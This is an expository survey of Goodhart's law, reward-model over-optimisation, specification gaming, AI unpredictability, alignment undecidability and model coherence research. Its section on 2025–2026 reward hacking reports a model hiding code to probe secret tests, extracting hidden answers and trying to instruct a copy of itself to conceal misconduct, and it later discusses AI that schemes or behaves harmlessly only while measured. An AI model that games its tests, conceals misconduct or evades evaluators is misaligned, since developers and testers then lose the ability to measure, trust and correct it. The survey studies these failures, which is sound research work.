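Searching through 1,000 candidates instead of 10 doubles the gap between the winner's proxy score and its true value. It also doubles the true value, so the extra search is still worthwhile, and the candidate with the highest proxy score is still the best one to pick. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect cannot be avoided. That is true of the gap, but designers who know the two variances can anticipate it by halving the winning score. This is why *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest kind to beat.

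The calculation predicts the size of the disappointment but not its form, because E is a single number that covers everything the proxy gets wrong. If the candidates are a chatbot's answers, a large E might mean that the answer is padded, flattering or confidently false.

### Errors with heavy tails

The result is much worse if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the chance that E exceeds x is 1/x² for every x above 1. Among 1,000 candidates, the largest error then averages about 56 and the second largest about 28. True values seldom fall outside −3 to 3, so the winner is decided almost entirely by error. The winner's true value averages about 0.1, compared with 2.29 when the errors are normal.

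Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They consider a search that accepts any candidate whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and let the threshold rise without limit. If the errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavy tail, the expected true value falls back to the average for all candidates, as if there had been no selection. If the tail is thin enough, as it is for normal errors, and the true value has no upper bound, the expected true value also rises without limit.

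Over-optimising a proxy can also do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising is merely useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal determines which applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that a proxy's errors are independent of the quality it is supposed to measure, since in practice the two are often related.

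### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices and used these as proxies. Then they optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, either by picking the highest-scoring of n answers or by reinforcement learning.

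The true score rose with the proxy score at first, then peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. Independent normal errors could not have caused the fall, because with errors of that kind more selection always helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the optimised answers became unlike the ones the proxy had learned from. For instance, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers get long enough.

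For best-of-n selection, the true score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the model originally produced. For best-of-n, the divergence equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 for n = 1,000. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

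The researchers chose this formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies suffered less from over-optimisation. This is good evidence that the damage can be forecast, at least when someone has a trusted measure of the truth to fit the curve to. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score itself. They also warn that their formula may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

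Developers commonly restrain reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving far from the original model. In these experiments, the penalty affected the true score much as stopping early did, though the researchers suspect this result depends on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the law. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. The best achievable gain was roughly proportional to

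√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller limits the gain, and optimising further than the data can support risks over-optimisation. Data help only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √(ln M) by about 41%. The law fitted the results closely, with R² between 97% and 99%, and Aouad and colleagues conclude that the whole process resembles picking among independent normal draws on the basis of noisy comparisons. That is close to the best-of-n example above.

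Kwa and colleagues checked the tails of two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. Most results looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They think future reward signals could have heavier tails, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world.

### What the optimised systems did

These curves show when the true score will fall, but someone has to look at the system to find out what it is doing. Lehman and colleagues collected many such discoveries from digital evolution. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for average ground speed over ten seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over.

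GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution, scored programs by the number of tests they passed. For a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. The evolved version always returned an empty list, which counted as ordered. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with the correct answers in a set of files. One program deleted the files, and then it and all its competitors received perfect scores.

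In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a braking system for aircraft landing on a carrier, and the result was a clear case of extremal Goodhart. The simulator penalised large forces, but a large enough force exceeded the biggest number the computer could store and came out as zero. Evolution almost immediately found braking that got near-perfect scores but would have been disastrous on a real aircraft. An engineer who knew only that evolution exploits gaps in the scoring could have expected trouble in each of these cases, but could hardly have guessed the empty list or the deleted files.

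Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied such failures more systematically. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of their networks. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as capability grew, and in four of those it fell abruptly.

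In one traffic task, an agent controlled some cars that had to join a busy highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the ramp, which let the many cars already on the highway drive at full speed but left the passengers on the ramp stranded. The earlier trend in scores gave little warning of this switch.

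More capable agents did not always do worse. In the Atari game, the researchers rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's own score as the true objective. Agents with larger networks flew better and did better on both measures, although some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

The smooth curves in Gao and colleagues' work and the abrupt drops in Pan and colleagues' are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Gao and colleagues mostly varied how hard they optimised against a given proxy. They compared only two sizes of language model and found almost the same amount of over-optimisation in both. In Pan and colleagues' traffic task, a larger network could carry out a strategy that a smaller one had never found. *Embedded Agency* argues on theoretical grounds that extremal Goodhart is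 harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

The experiments described so far used small agents or much older language models, but reward hacking also occurs in recent language models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures it in models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. On identical tasks, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose training relied on reinforcement learning, exploited weaknesses in the scoring substantially more often than the closely related V3. This fits the idea that heavier optimisation for a score leads to more gaming of it, though other differences between the two models could also explain the result. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also cites a finding that training on harmless reward hacks can lead to new kinds of hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour.

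METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, encountered the problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as any attempt to exploit a bug in the test environment or use a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

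METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts this roughly level with Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. When METR counted the cheating attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. Discarding those attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

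A test score is itself a proxy, here for what a model can do when it works as instructed. METR had foreseen cheating and had a standard rule for it, but the model cheated so often on the tasks that mattered most that the rule could not make the measurement reliable. METR adds that the rate of cheating may also depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks, so the figures do not describe a fixed trait of the model.

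### Patching the objective

Engineers can answer that failures of this kind are predictable as a class. Lehman and colleagues write that the most common source of surprise in digital evolution is probably a gap between what experimenters meant to select for and what they actually selected for. An experienced designer therefore expects loopholes, looks for them and closes them.

This often works. In one experiment, simulated animals were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The experimenters had always presented the two in turn, and networks evolved that ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. Randomising the order solved the problem. The GenProg researchers changed their tests or banned certain tricks, and eventually obtained properly repaired programs.

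Often, though, the patch only changes which failure appears. Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started out lowest. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole and scored almost ten times better without jumping, by toppling over so that the foot of the pole swung into the air.

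William Punch had a similar experience when he searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms with a group of physicists. The search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model to forbid this, the next solutions broke a different law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Fixes for language models can fail too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern of over-optimisation in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Long answers were a known symptom of over-optimisation, so the experimenters added a correction for length. This did not reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

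Charles Ofria's experiment with self-copying programs suggests that some patches last because they measure the very thing the experimenter wants to control. Ofria wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that had sped up. The programs evolved to recognise the test and stop copying while it lasted. He then made the test inputs look like the ordinary ones. This blocked one way of passing the test, but programs evolved that used their speed-improving tricks only some of the time, at random, and many of them still passed. Finally, he measured copying rates in the programs' normal lives and removed any line that copied faster than its ancestors, which worked.

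For most real aims, such a direct measure does not exist. A proxy is unhackable if improving it can never lower the true reward. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, Skalse and colleagues (2022) found that, aside from trivial cases, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. By that standard, almost every patched objective is still hackable. However, the result covers every possible policy, and an actual search may never come near the policies that the proxy and the true reward rank differently.

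Developers can also reduce over-optimisation without having to predict the next failure, by collecting fresh human judgements during training and retraining the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k such rounds would raise the final true score by βd ln k, where β is here the constant for reinforcement learning. Ten rounds would add about 2.3βd. The estimate assumes that the constants stay the same across rounds, and the extra rounds do not reduce regressional errors.

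All these remedies depend on someone recognising a bad result. Krcah's scores looked excellent until he watched the creatures move. METR is somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But OpenAI also reported incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR says that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. It says that, without deep access to the developer's internal systems, the usual tests before release cannot determine whether such models have improved or are hiding their faults.

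## The view that a capable agent's ends can be foreseen but its means cannot

The objective in chess is almost completely clear, because a program that wins has done what its designers wanted. Yet the designers of a strong program cannot predict its moves. Some writers conclude that great ability is enough to make an agent's actions unpredictable, but that it also makes the result easier to predict.

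### Vinge's principle

In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict its moves exactly could have played at least as well by making the same ones. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted its moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, makes the general claim that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones when perfect play is out of reach. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When he tried to write a story about artificially amplified human intelligence, the editor John Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

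The condition about perfect play matters in tic-tac-toe, where a person who knows the basic strategies already plays perfectly, so even a vastly superior mind can only draw. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that this holds only if neither player can act outside the game. A machine that could reach the internet might pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

Arbital also limits the principle to prediction without a machine. A reader points out that a person could, in theory, work through Deep Blue's whole computation on paper and find its next move. This would take too long to be useful in a game, but it shows that the principle concerns what a forecaster can do with limited time and resources.

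Unpredictable moves do not prove superior intelligence. Arbital notes that a system may surprise people because it searches among options they find hard to think about, even if it is less capable than they are overall. For example, Thompson's evolved circuit could only tell two signals apart, but its design still baffled an expert.

Weaker players can also learn to predict some of a stronger player's moves. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes puzzles that illustrate ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to f5, while a grandmaster preferred h5. After studying the idea behind such moves, the grandmaster scored two points higher, out of four, on this type of puzzle. The sample is tiny, and the result fits Vinge's principle, since the grandmaster got better at predicting AlphaZero by learning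 to play more like it.

### Why the result is easier to predict than the moves

Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's turns, an observer estimates the probability of every legal move. A second player chooses its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but against a human master, the observer expects Deep Blue to win and the random player to lose.

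Suppose that on every turn the observer gives a total probability of 10% to moves that are losing blunders. Over 40 turns, the random player has about a 1.5% chance (0.9⁴⁰) of avoiding them all. Deep Blue avoids nearly all of them, because the 10% reflected only the observer's inability to tell good moves from bad ones. An unexpected move by the random player is therefore probably a mistake, whereas the observer should suspect that an unexpected move by Deep Blue is better than it looks.

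Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do next, but fairly sure what result it will achieve. This is almost the reverse of Lorenz's model, where a small uncertainty about the present grows into a large one about the future. In chess, a strong player keeps correcting for whatever the opponent does, so many different sequences of moves lead to the same result.

An observer's confidence that a strong game-playing program will win depends on how strong its opponent is. If two equally strong programs play each other, the observer can predict neither the moves nor the winner.

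### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned this reasoning into a proof. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person.
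2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Making the same decisions makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence, so the supposition is false.

The argument applies only if the person can predict every decision. Someone who correctly predicted 99 of a program's 100 moves might still lose because of the one they got wrong. That person would be a weaker player than the program, so there would be no contradiction. The proof therefore does not rule out a forecaster who is right most of the time.

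The second step assumes that the prediction arrives in time to be useful. A person who needs a year to work out each move cannot play it in a timed game. The third step assumes that the person relies on their own ability. Someone with a copy of the program could run it first and repeat its decisions without becoming any smarter. If we count the person and the copy as one system, that system is as smart as the superintelligence, but this does not contradict a definition that compares the superintelligence with unaided people.

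The proof also does not prevent us from knowing limits on what a system can do. If the software that runs a chess match rejects illegal moves, spectators can be certain that no rook will move diagonally, however strong the players are. An engineer who proves that a program cannot send data over a network likewise knows something about all its future actions without being able to predict any one of them.

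Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, but he concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible forever. That conclusion also requires the premise that safety depends on predicting every specific action, which the proof does not establish.

Yampolskiy also reports objections from other writers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that a superintelligence would spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and that competing agents would follow economic logic in some respects. The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the laws of physics rule out some possibilities. Yampolskiy himself thinks sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on certain intermediate goals, whatever their final goals. These are forecasts of broad results, so they could all be correct even if his proof is sound.

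### Whether alignment requires prediction

An Alignment Forum article, *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, tries to show that agents become gradually harder to predict as their intelligence increases. More intelligent agents have better models of their surroundings, and these models help determine what they do. People therefore have to capture a better model to predict a more intelligent agent's actions. Once the agent's model is much better than their own, the article argues, exact prediction becomes impossible.

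People could instead try to predict what the agent values. The article argues that this also becomes harder, because the agent uses its model to work out how valuable each course of action is. The prediction must also be more accurate, since a more capable agent can do more damage by pursuing a slightly wrong goal. Alignment means making an AI's behaviour or goals match what people want, and the article argues that nobody can establish this match without predicting either the behaviour or the goals. It concludes that alignment becomes harder as intelligence increases, though good approximations may remain possible.

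The first part of this argument does not always hold. A driver who always finds the fastest route is easier to predict than one who gets lost, provided the forecaster has the same map and traffic reports. Greater competence makes an agent harder to predict only when the forecaster cannot work out the best action. The claim about accuracy seems stronger, because an error in the goal that hardly matters in a weak agent may become serious in one that can act on it in many more ways, as happened when Pan and colleagues gave their traffic agents larger neural networks.

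Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on what they call the prediction problem, also deny that knowing a system's goal is an easy alternative to predicting its actions. If the goal is only a summary of what the system tends to do, people must know what it will do before they can know the goal. If the system learned its goal in training, people may have misread it. For example, a robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze may in fact prefer red floors, and may start painting the ground if it gets some paint. They argue that only a goal written directly into the system would solve the problem, and see no prospect of this for the kinds of system most likely to reach general intelligence.

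Deep Blue's programmers could be confident about what it would try to do because they had written its criterion for choosing moves into the program. The makers of a language model know the score they trained it on, but as the previous section showed, that score may be a poor guide to what the model does.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that no simple procedure could predict with certainty whether a highly intelligent system will act safely. If such a procedure existed, the system could apply it to itself and learn the result of its deliberation before deliberating, which they think no intelligent system can do. They acknowledge that this premise rests on intuition, and it seems too broad. A system with no means of sending messages can be certain that it will send none, however long it deliberates. They also accept that their argument does not rule out forecasts that give probabilities.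 People often predict their own choices with some confidence, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some writers look for a firmer limit on prediction in the theory of computation. The halting problem is the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single algorithm can do this correctly for every program and input.

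Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) apply this result to safety. Suppose an algorithm could determine whether any given program would ever harm people. To find out whether a program X halts on some input, we could write a new program that runs X on that input inside a sealed simulation and does something harmful if X finishes. The new program would be harmful exactly when X halts, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

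Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves the theorem with the same kind of construction. The new program first runs X and, if X halts, then behaves like a program that has the property.

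Both theorems show that any checking algorithm must fail on some program, but not that it must fail on the program we care about. For any single program, a correct algorithm trivially exists, because either the algorithm that always answers "harmful" or the one that always answers "harmless" is right. The hard part is finding out which, and the theorems don't rule out doing that for a particular program.

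Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves like a calculator. Engineers can still build reliable calculators because they only need to check the designs they use. Similarly, Sevilla and Burden (2021) replied that Alfonseca and colleagues' result does not apply to AI systems whose harmful behaviour does not depend on running arbitrary programs.

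Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a highly intelligent system could probably run any program, as language models with external memory already can, so its makers have to show that it is safe. That demand is reasonable, but being able to run any program does not make a system impossible to check. Its designers could stop every computation after a fixed number of steps and have the system do nothing if it has no answer by then. We would then know that it always reaches a decision, whatever program it was running.

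Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They recommend building systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, since engineers can combine these into an unlimited number of provably aligned systems. They would also require every system to stop after finitely many steps.

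Current language models are not built this way. Gradient descent sets their parameters, and nobody has a formal definition of harm against which to prove anything about the result. Both are serious practical obstacles, but neither follows from Rice's theorem. A standard network produces each piece of text in a fixed number of operations, so the computation always halts. The network is hard to check because it has too many possible inputs to try them all.

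### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict what it will do without, in effect, carrying out all its steps. To know its state after a million steps, a forecaster would have to compute all million. This is a claim about individual processes, unlike the theorems of Turing and Rice. It limits how quickly a forecaster can get an answer, but a faster computer running a copy of the process could still finish before the original does.

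Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to fixed local rules. They found that some irreducible systems become predictable if the forecaster ignores small-scale details and follows the overall pattern. A forecast that Deep Blue will win a chess game similarly ignores the individual moves.

| Result | What it covers | What it rules out | What remains possible |
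|---|---|---|---|
| Halting problem | All programs and all inputs | One algorithm that always determines whether a program stops | Answers for particular programs, or a time limit that forces a program to stop |
| Rice's theorem | All programs, for any non-trivial property of what they compute | One algorithm that always determines whether a program has the property | Proofs about programs designed to be checked |
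| Computational irreducibility | Certain individual processes | A shortcut to the detailed result | Running a faster copy, or predicting the overall pattern |

### Measuring how consistently models fail

An agent's ends are foreseeable only if it pursues them consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that people who fear a superintelligence will relentlessly pursue the wrong goal are assuming it will be "supercoherent". Humans are very intelligent, but they often undermine their own plans and change their objectives. His "hot mess" theory is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

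His first evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked these by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single, self-consistent set of goals explained their behaviour. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. With so few judges, this mainly shows how some people use the words "intelligence" and "coherence".

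Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on language models. They gave the same model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the difference between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how much individual attempts differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if all its error comes from inconsistency.

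Suppose a coding task has ten tests, each scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The target is 1 on every test. System A always passes the same eight tests and always fails the other two. System B passes each test in 80% of its attempts. Both systems fail a fifth of the time, so they have the same error of 0.2.

For system A, two of the ten average results are 0 instead of 1, which gives a squared bias of 0.2 and no variance. For system B, every average is 0.8, so the squared bias is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. System C is like B but passes each test in 90% of its attempts.

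| System | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always fails the same two tests | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| B: passes each test 80% of the time | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| C: passes each test 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

An engineer who has seen system A fail once knows which tests it will fail next time, but system B could fail any of them. System C is better than B and has less variance, yet its error-incoherence is higher because its squared bias has fallen by a larger proportion. Error-incoherence describes the kind of errors a system makes, not how many it makes.

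### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench). They also asked about attitudes relevant to safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They took at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they placed ten different sets of worked examples before each question and sampled three answers with each set.

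Error-incoherence was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer, and in the software tasks it rose with the number of actions. In one of the most variable cases, Sonnet 4 kept switching between two opposite answers to a question about being disconnected.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain this result. To check, the researchers split the answers to each GPQA question at the median amount of reasoning for that question. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the group with more reasoning. They found the same for the software tasks when they split the attempts by number of actions.

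This makes difficulty an unlikely explanation, but it does not prove that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. The pattern could come partly from the questions, because a short chain of reasoning may support only one or two of the answer choices, while a long one could plausibly lead to any of them. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

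Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were also more consistent on easy questions, but error-incoherence stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, although the trend was noisy. Gemma3 and Llama3 models gave broadly similar results, except that Llama3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest questions.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser minimising a simple function. Larger networks got closer to the minimum, but their bias fell faster than their variance, apparently because they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

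Averaging several answers also made errors more consistent. In an experiment with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. With system B's figures, averaging four independent answers would reduce the variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and the error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. Averaging is rarely possible when a system acts in the world, because it cannot undo an action and try again.

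### Criticism of the measure

The blogger RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that "incoherence" is a misleading name. A superintelligence with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would count as highly incoherent even if it almost never failed, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thinks that most of the paper's experiments showed coherence staying the same or increasing with model size.

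Sohl-Dickstein replied that the measure describes the composition of errors and that he would much prefer errors dominated by variance, because any unintended goal would then at least vary between copies of a model and from one moment to the next. He called the effect of task length extremely robust and the effect of model size complex. He also noted that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of three settings, but those two were the survey of 15 people and the small imitation optimisers, so they provide little evidence about large language models. He apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post and revised it. Another reply on behalf of the researchers suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

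The two also disagree about deception. Sohl-Dickstein counts an AI's scheming against its makers as bias, because it consistently brings about a result they do not want. RobertM answers that such an AI might behave harmlessly while being measured, in which case the experiments would not detect the bias.

A commenter on the criticism points out that the best strategy is sometimes random. A good rock-paper-scissors player varies its moves and would score as incoherent on a measure that treated all variation as error. The paper's tasks avoid this problem because each multiple-choice question has one right answer and each piece of software has a fixed set of tests to pass.

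That choice of tasks also limits what the experiments can show. Hägele and colleagues say they can measure bias only against a well-defined target, so they cannot say much about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. They did not investigate why error-incoherence rises. They also believe their tasks rewarded what the designers wanted. They worry that if the training objective were wrong, a highly capable model would pursue it consistently, and bias would then account for most of its errors. The experiments date from the summer of 2025, and newer models can complete much longer tasks.

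### Other tests of coherence

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) claimed that language models have coherent preferences when they choose between pairs of statements, and that larger models are more coherent. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested this with ladders of statements that vary by degree, comparing each rung with 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose a statement more often the higher it is on the ladder. The models were less coherent than the earlier work suggested, and whether they reasoned before answering seemed to matter more than their size.

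This need not contradict Hägele and colleagues' result about longer reasoning. A model's preferences may be more coherent when it reasons than when it answers immediately, even though its mistakes become less consistent as the reasoning gets longer. In their own experiments, larger reasoning budgets made errors slightly more consistent.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) sets a stricter standard for models that act on people's behalf, under which their behaviour should change when, and only when, a relevant detail changes. It tested nine leading models in new scenarios and concludes that they lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment. It also cites a finding that whether a model disclosed that it was an AI depended more on the wording of the question than on the choice of model. Predicting disclosure therefore required knowing the wording as well as the model.

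*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) expects AI systems to become more coherent. It cites evidence that larger models have more consistent preferences, and notes that developers now train models to judge their own reliability and to ignore irrelevant changes in a prompt. It also expects more pressure toward coherence where many AI systems work together, because each must be predictable enough for the others to plan around it.

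## Whether the same training, run twice, gives the same system

Two training runs with the same seed, data and rounding at every step produce exactly the same network. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) confirmed this for their set-up in *The Butterfly Effect* before they began to disturb it. Ordinary training is less repeatable because seeds differ and graphics chips can round the same calculation differently from one run to the next. How much these differences matter depends on how far training amplifies them and on whether the resulting networks behave differently or only have different parameters.

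### The spawn-and-perturb experiment

Earlier researchers had trained a network for a while, copied it, and continued the two copies with different random orders of the data. The copies then received new random differences at every later step, so nobody could tell how much any one of them mattered. Kwok and colleagues made a single change instead:

1. Choose the starting parameters, either random or from a pretrained network.
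2. Train the network until time t.
3. Copy it and add a small perturbation to the parameters of one copy.
4. Train both copies to the end on the same data in the same order, with the same random alterations to the images.
5. Measure how far apart the two finished networks are.

Any difference at the end must come from the one perturbation, and varying t shows when training is sensitive to it. The main network tested was ResNet-20, an image classifier trained for 25,000 steps to sort small photographs into ten classes.

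The main measure was the loss barrier. Take the parameters θ and θ′ of the two finished networks, blend them in various proportions, and calculate the loss of each blend. The barrier is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − [αL(θ) + (1 − α)L(θ′)].

In the two-valley loss that Hofmann analysed, (x² − 1)²/4, one run might end at −1 and another at 1. The loss is zero at both points but ¼ at their average, x = 0, so the barrier between them is ¼. Two runs that ended in the same valley would have no barrier between them. Two large networks can have a barrier on the straight line between them and still be connected by a curved path of low loss, like those Draxler and colleagues found.

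At the very start of training, a perturbation of 0.01% of the size of the initial weights led to large barriers, even when only one weight was changed. Changing a single weight by this amount was well below the noise from hardware rounding, so even two runs with the same seed could end up on opposite sides of a barrier.

The barriers were much lower when the experimenters applied the same perturbations 0.5% of the way through training, after about 125 steps. Past the halfway point, only perturbations about 10% the size of the initial weights produced any barrier. A wider, shallower network was more stable at the start, as was one trained with a more gradual increase in step size. Combining the two changes improved stability further but did not remove the barriers.

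Kwok and colleagues describe pretrained networks as orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. They pretrained a larger classifier on photographs from 100 classes and fine-tuned it on the ten-class task. After perturbations of up to 1%, the barrier between copies was 0.00 to two decimal places. The copies' parameters still moved apart, by a distance of 39.4 after a perturbation of 0.001% and 40.4 after one of 1%. Distance between parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether two networks have settled in different valleys.

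More pretraining did not always make training more stable. The researchers fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. On one of these two tasks it was also the most accurate, with 91% correct against 84% for the version with the least pretraining, so instability did not mean poor performance. Longer pretraining also made OLMo, a billion-parameter language model, less stable in some cases when the researchers fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. They suspect that long pretraining fits a model too closely to its original data and makes it brittle, but they did not test this.

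### Whether the difference grows exponentially

If training is chaotic, a tiny difference should at first grow exponentially. Kwok and colleagues found no such growth in either the distance between parameters or the barrier. Other researchers have measured positive Lyapunov exponents in training, though in smaller networks and with unusually large steps.

Danovski and colleagues trained their 83-parameter network to recognise three species of iris from four measurements of each flower. They changed every starting parameter by up to one hundred-millionth and tracked the distance between the parameters of the original and altered networks during training. With a small step size of 0.01, the distance usually grew over the long run, but unevenly and not exponentially. The two networks' loss curves coincided throughout, so comparing them would not have revealed that the parameters were moving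 apart.

With a step size of 1, the distance grew exponentially at first. The average Lyapunov exponent was about 0.33 per step, so the distance doubled about every two steps. This average excludes starting points that showed no clear exponential growth.

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, repeated the measurement on a network with about 51,000 parameters that learned to read handwritten digits. At a step size of 10, the exponent averaged 0.68, so a difference roughly doubles at each step, as under Lorenz's doubling rule. In one example, the exponential growth lasted about 30 steps before the distance levelled off. At the average rate, 30 steps would multiply a difference by about 700 million, enough to turn a change of one part in a hundred million in a parameter into a difference as large as the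 parameter itself.

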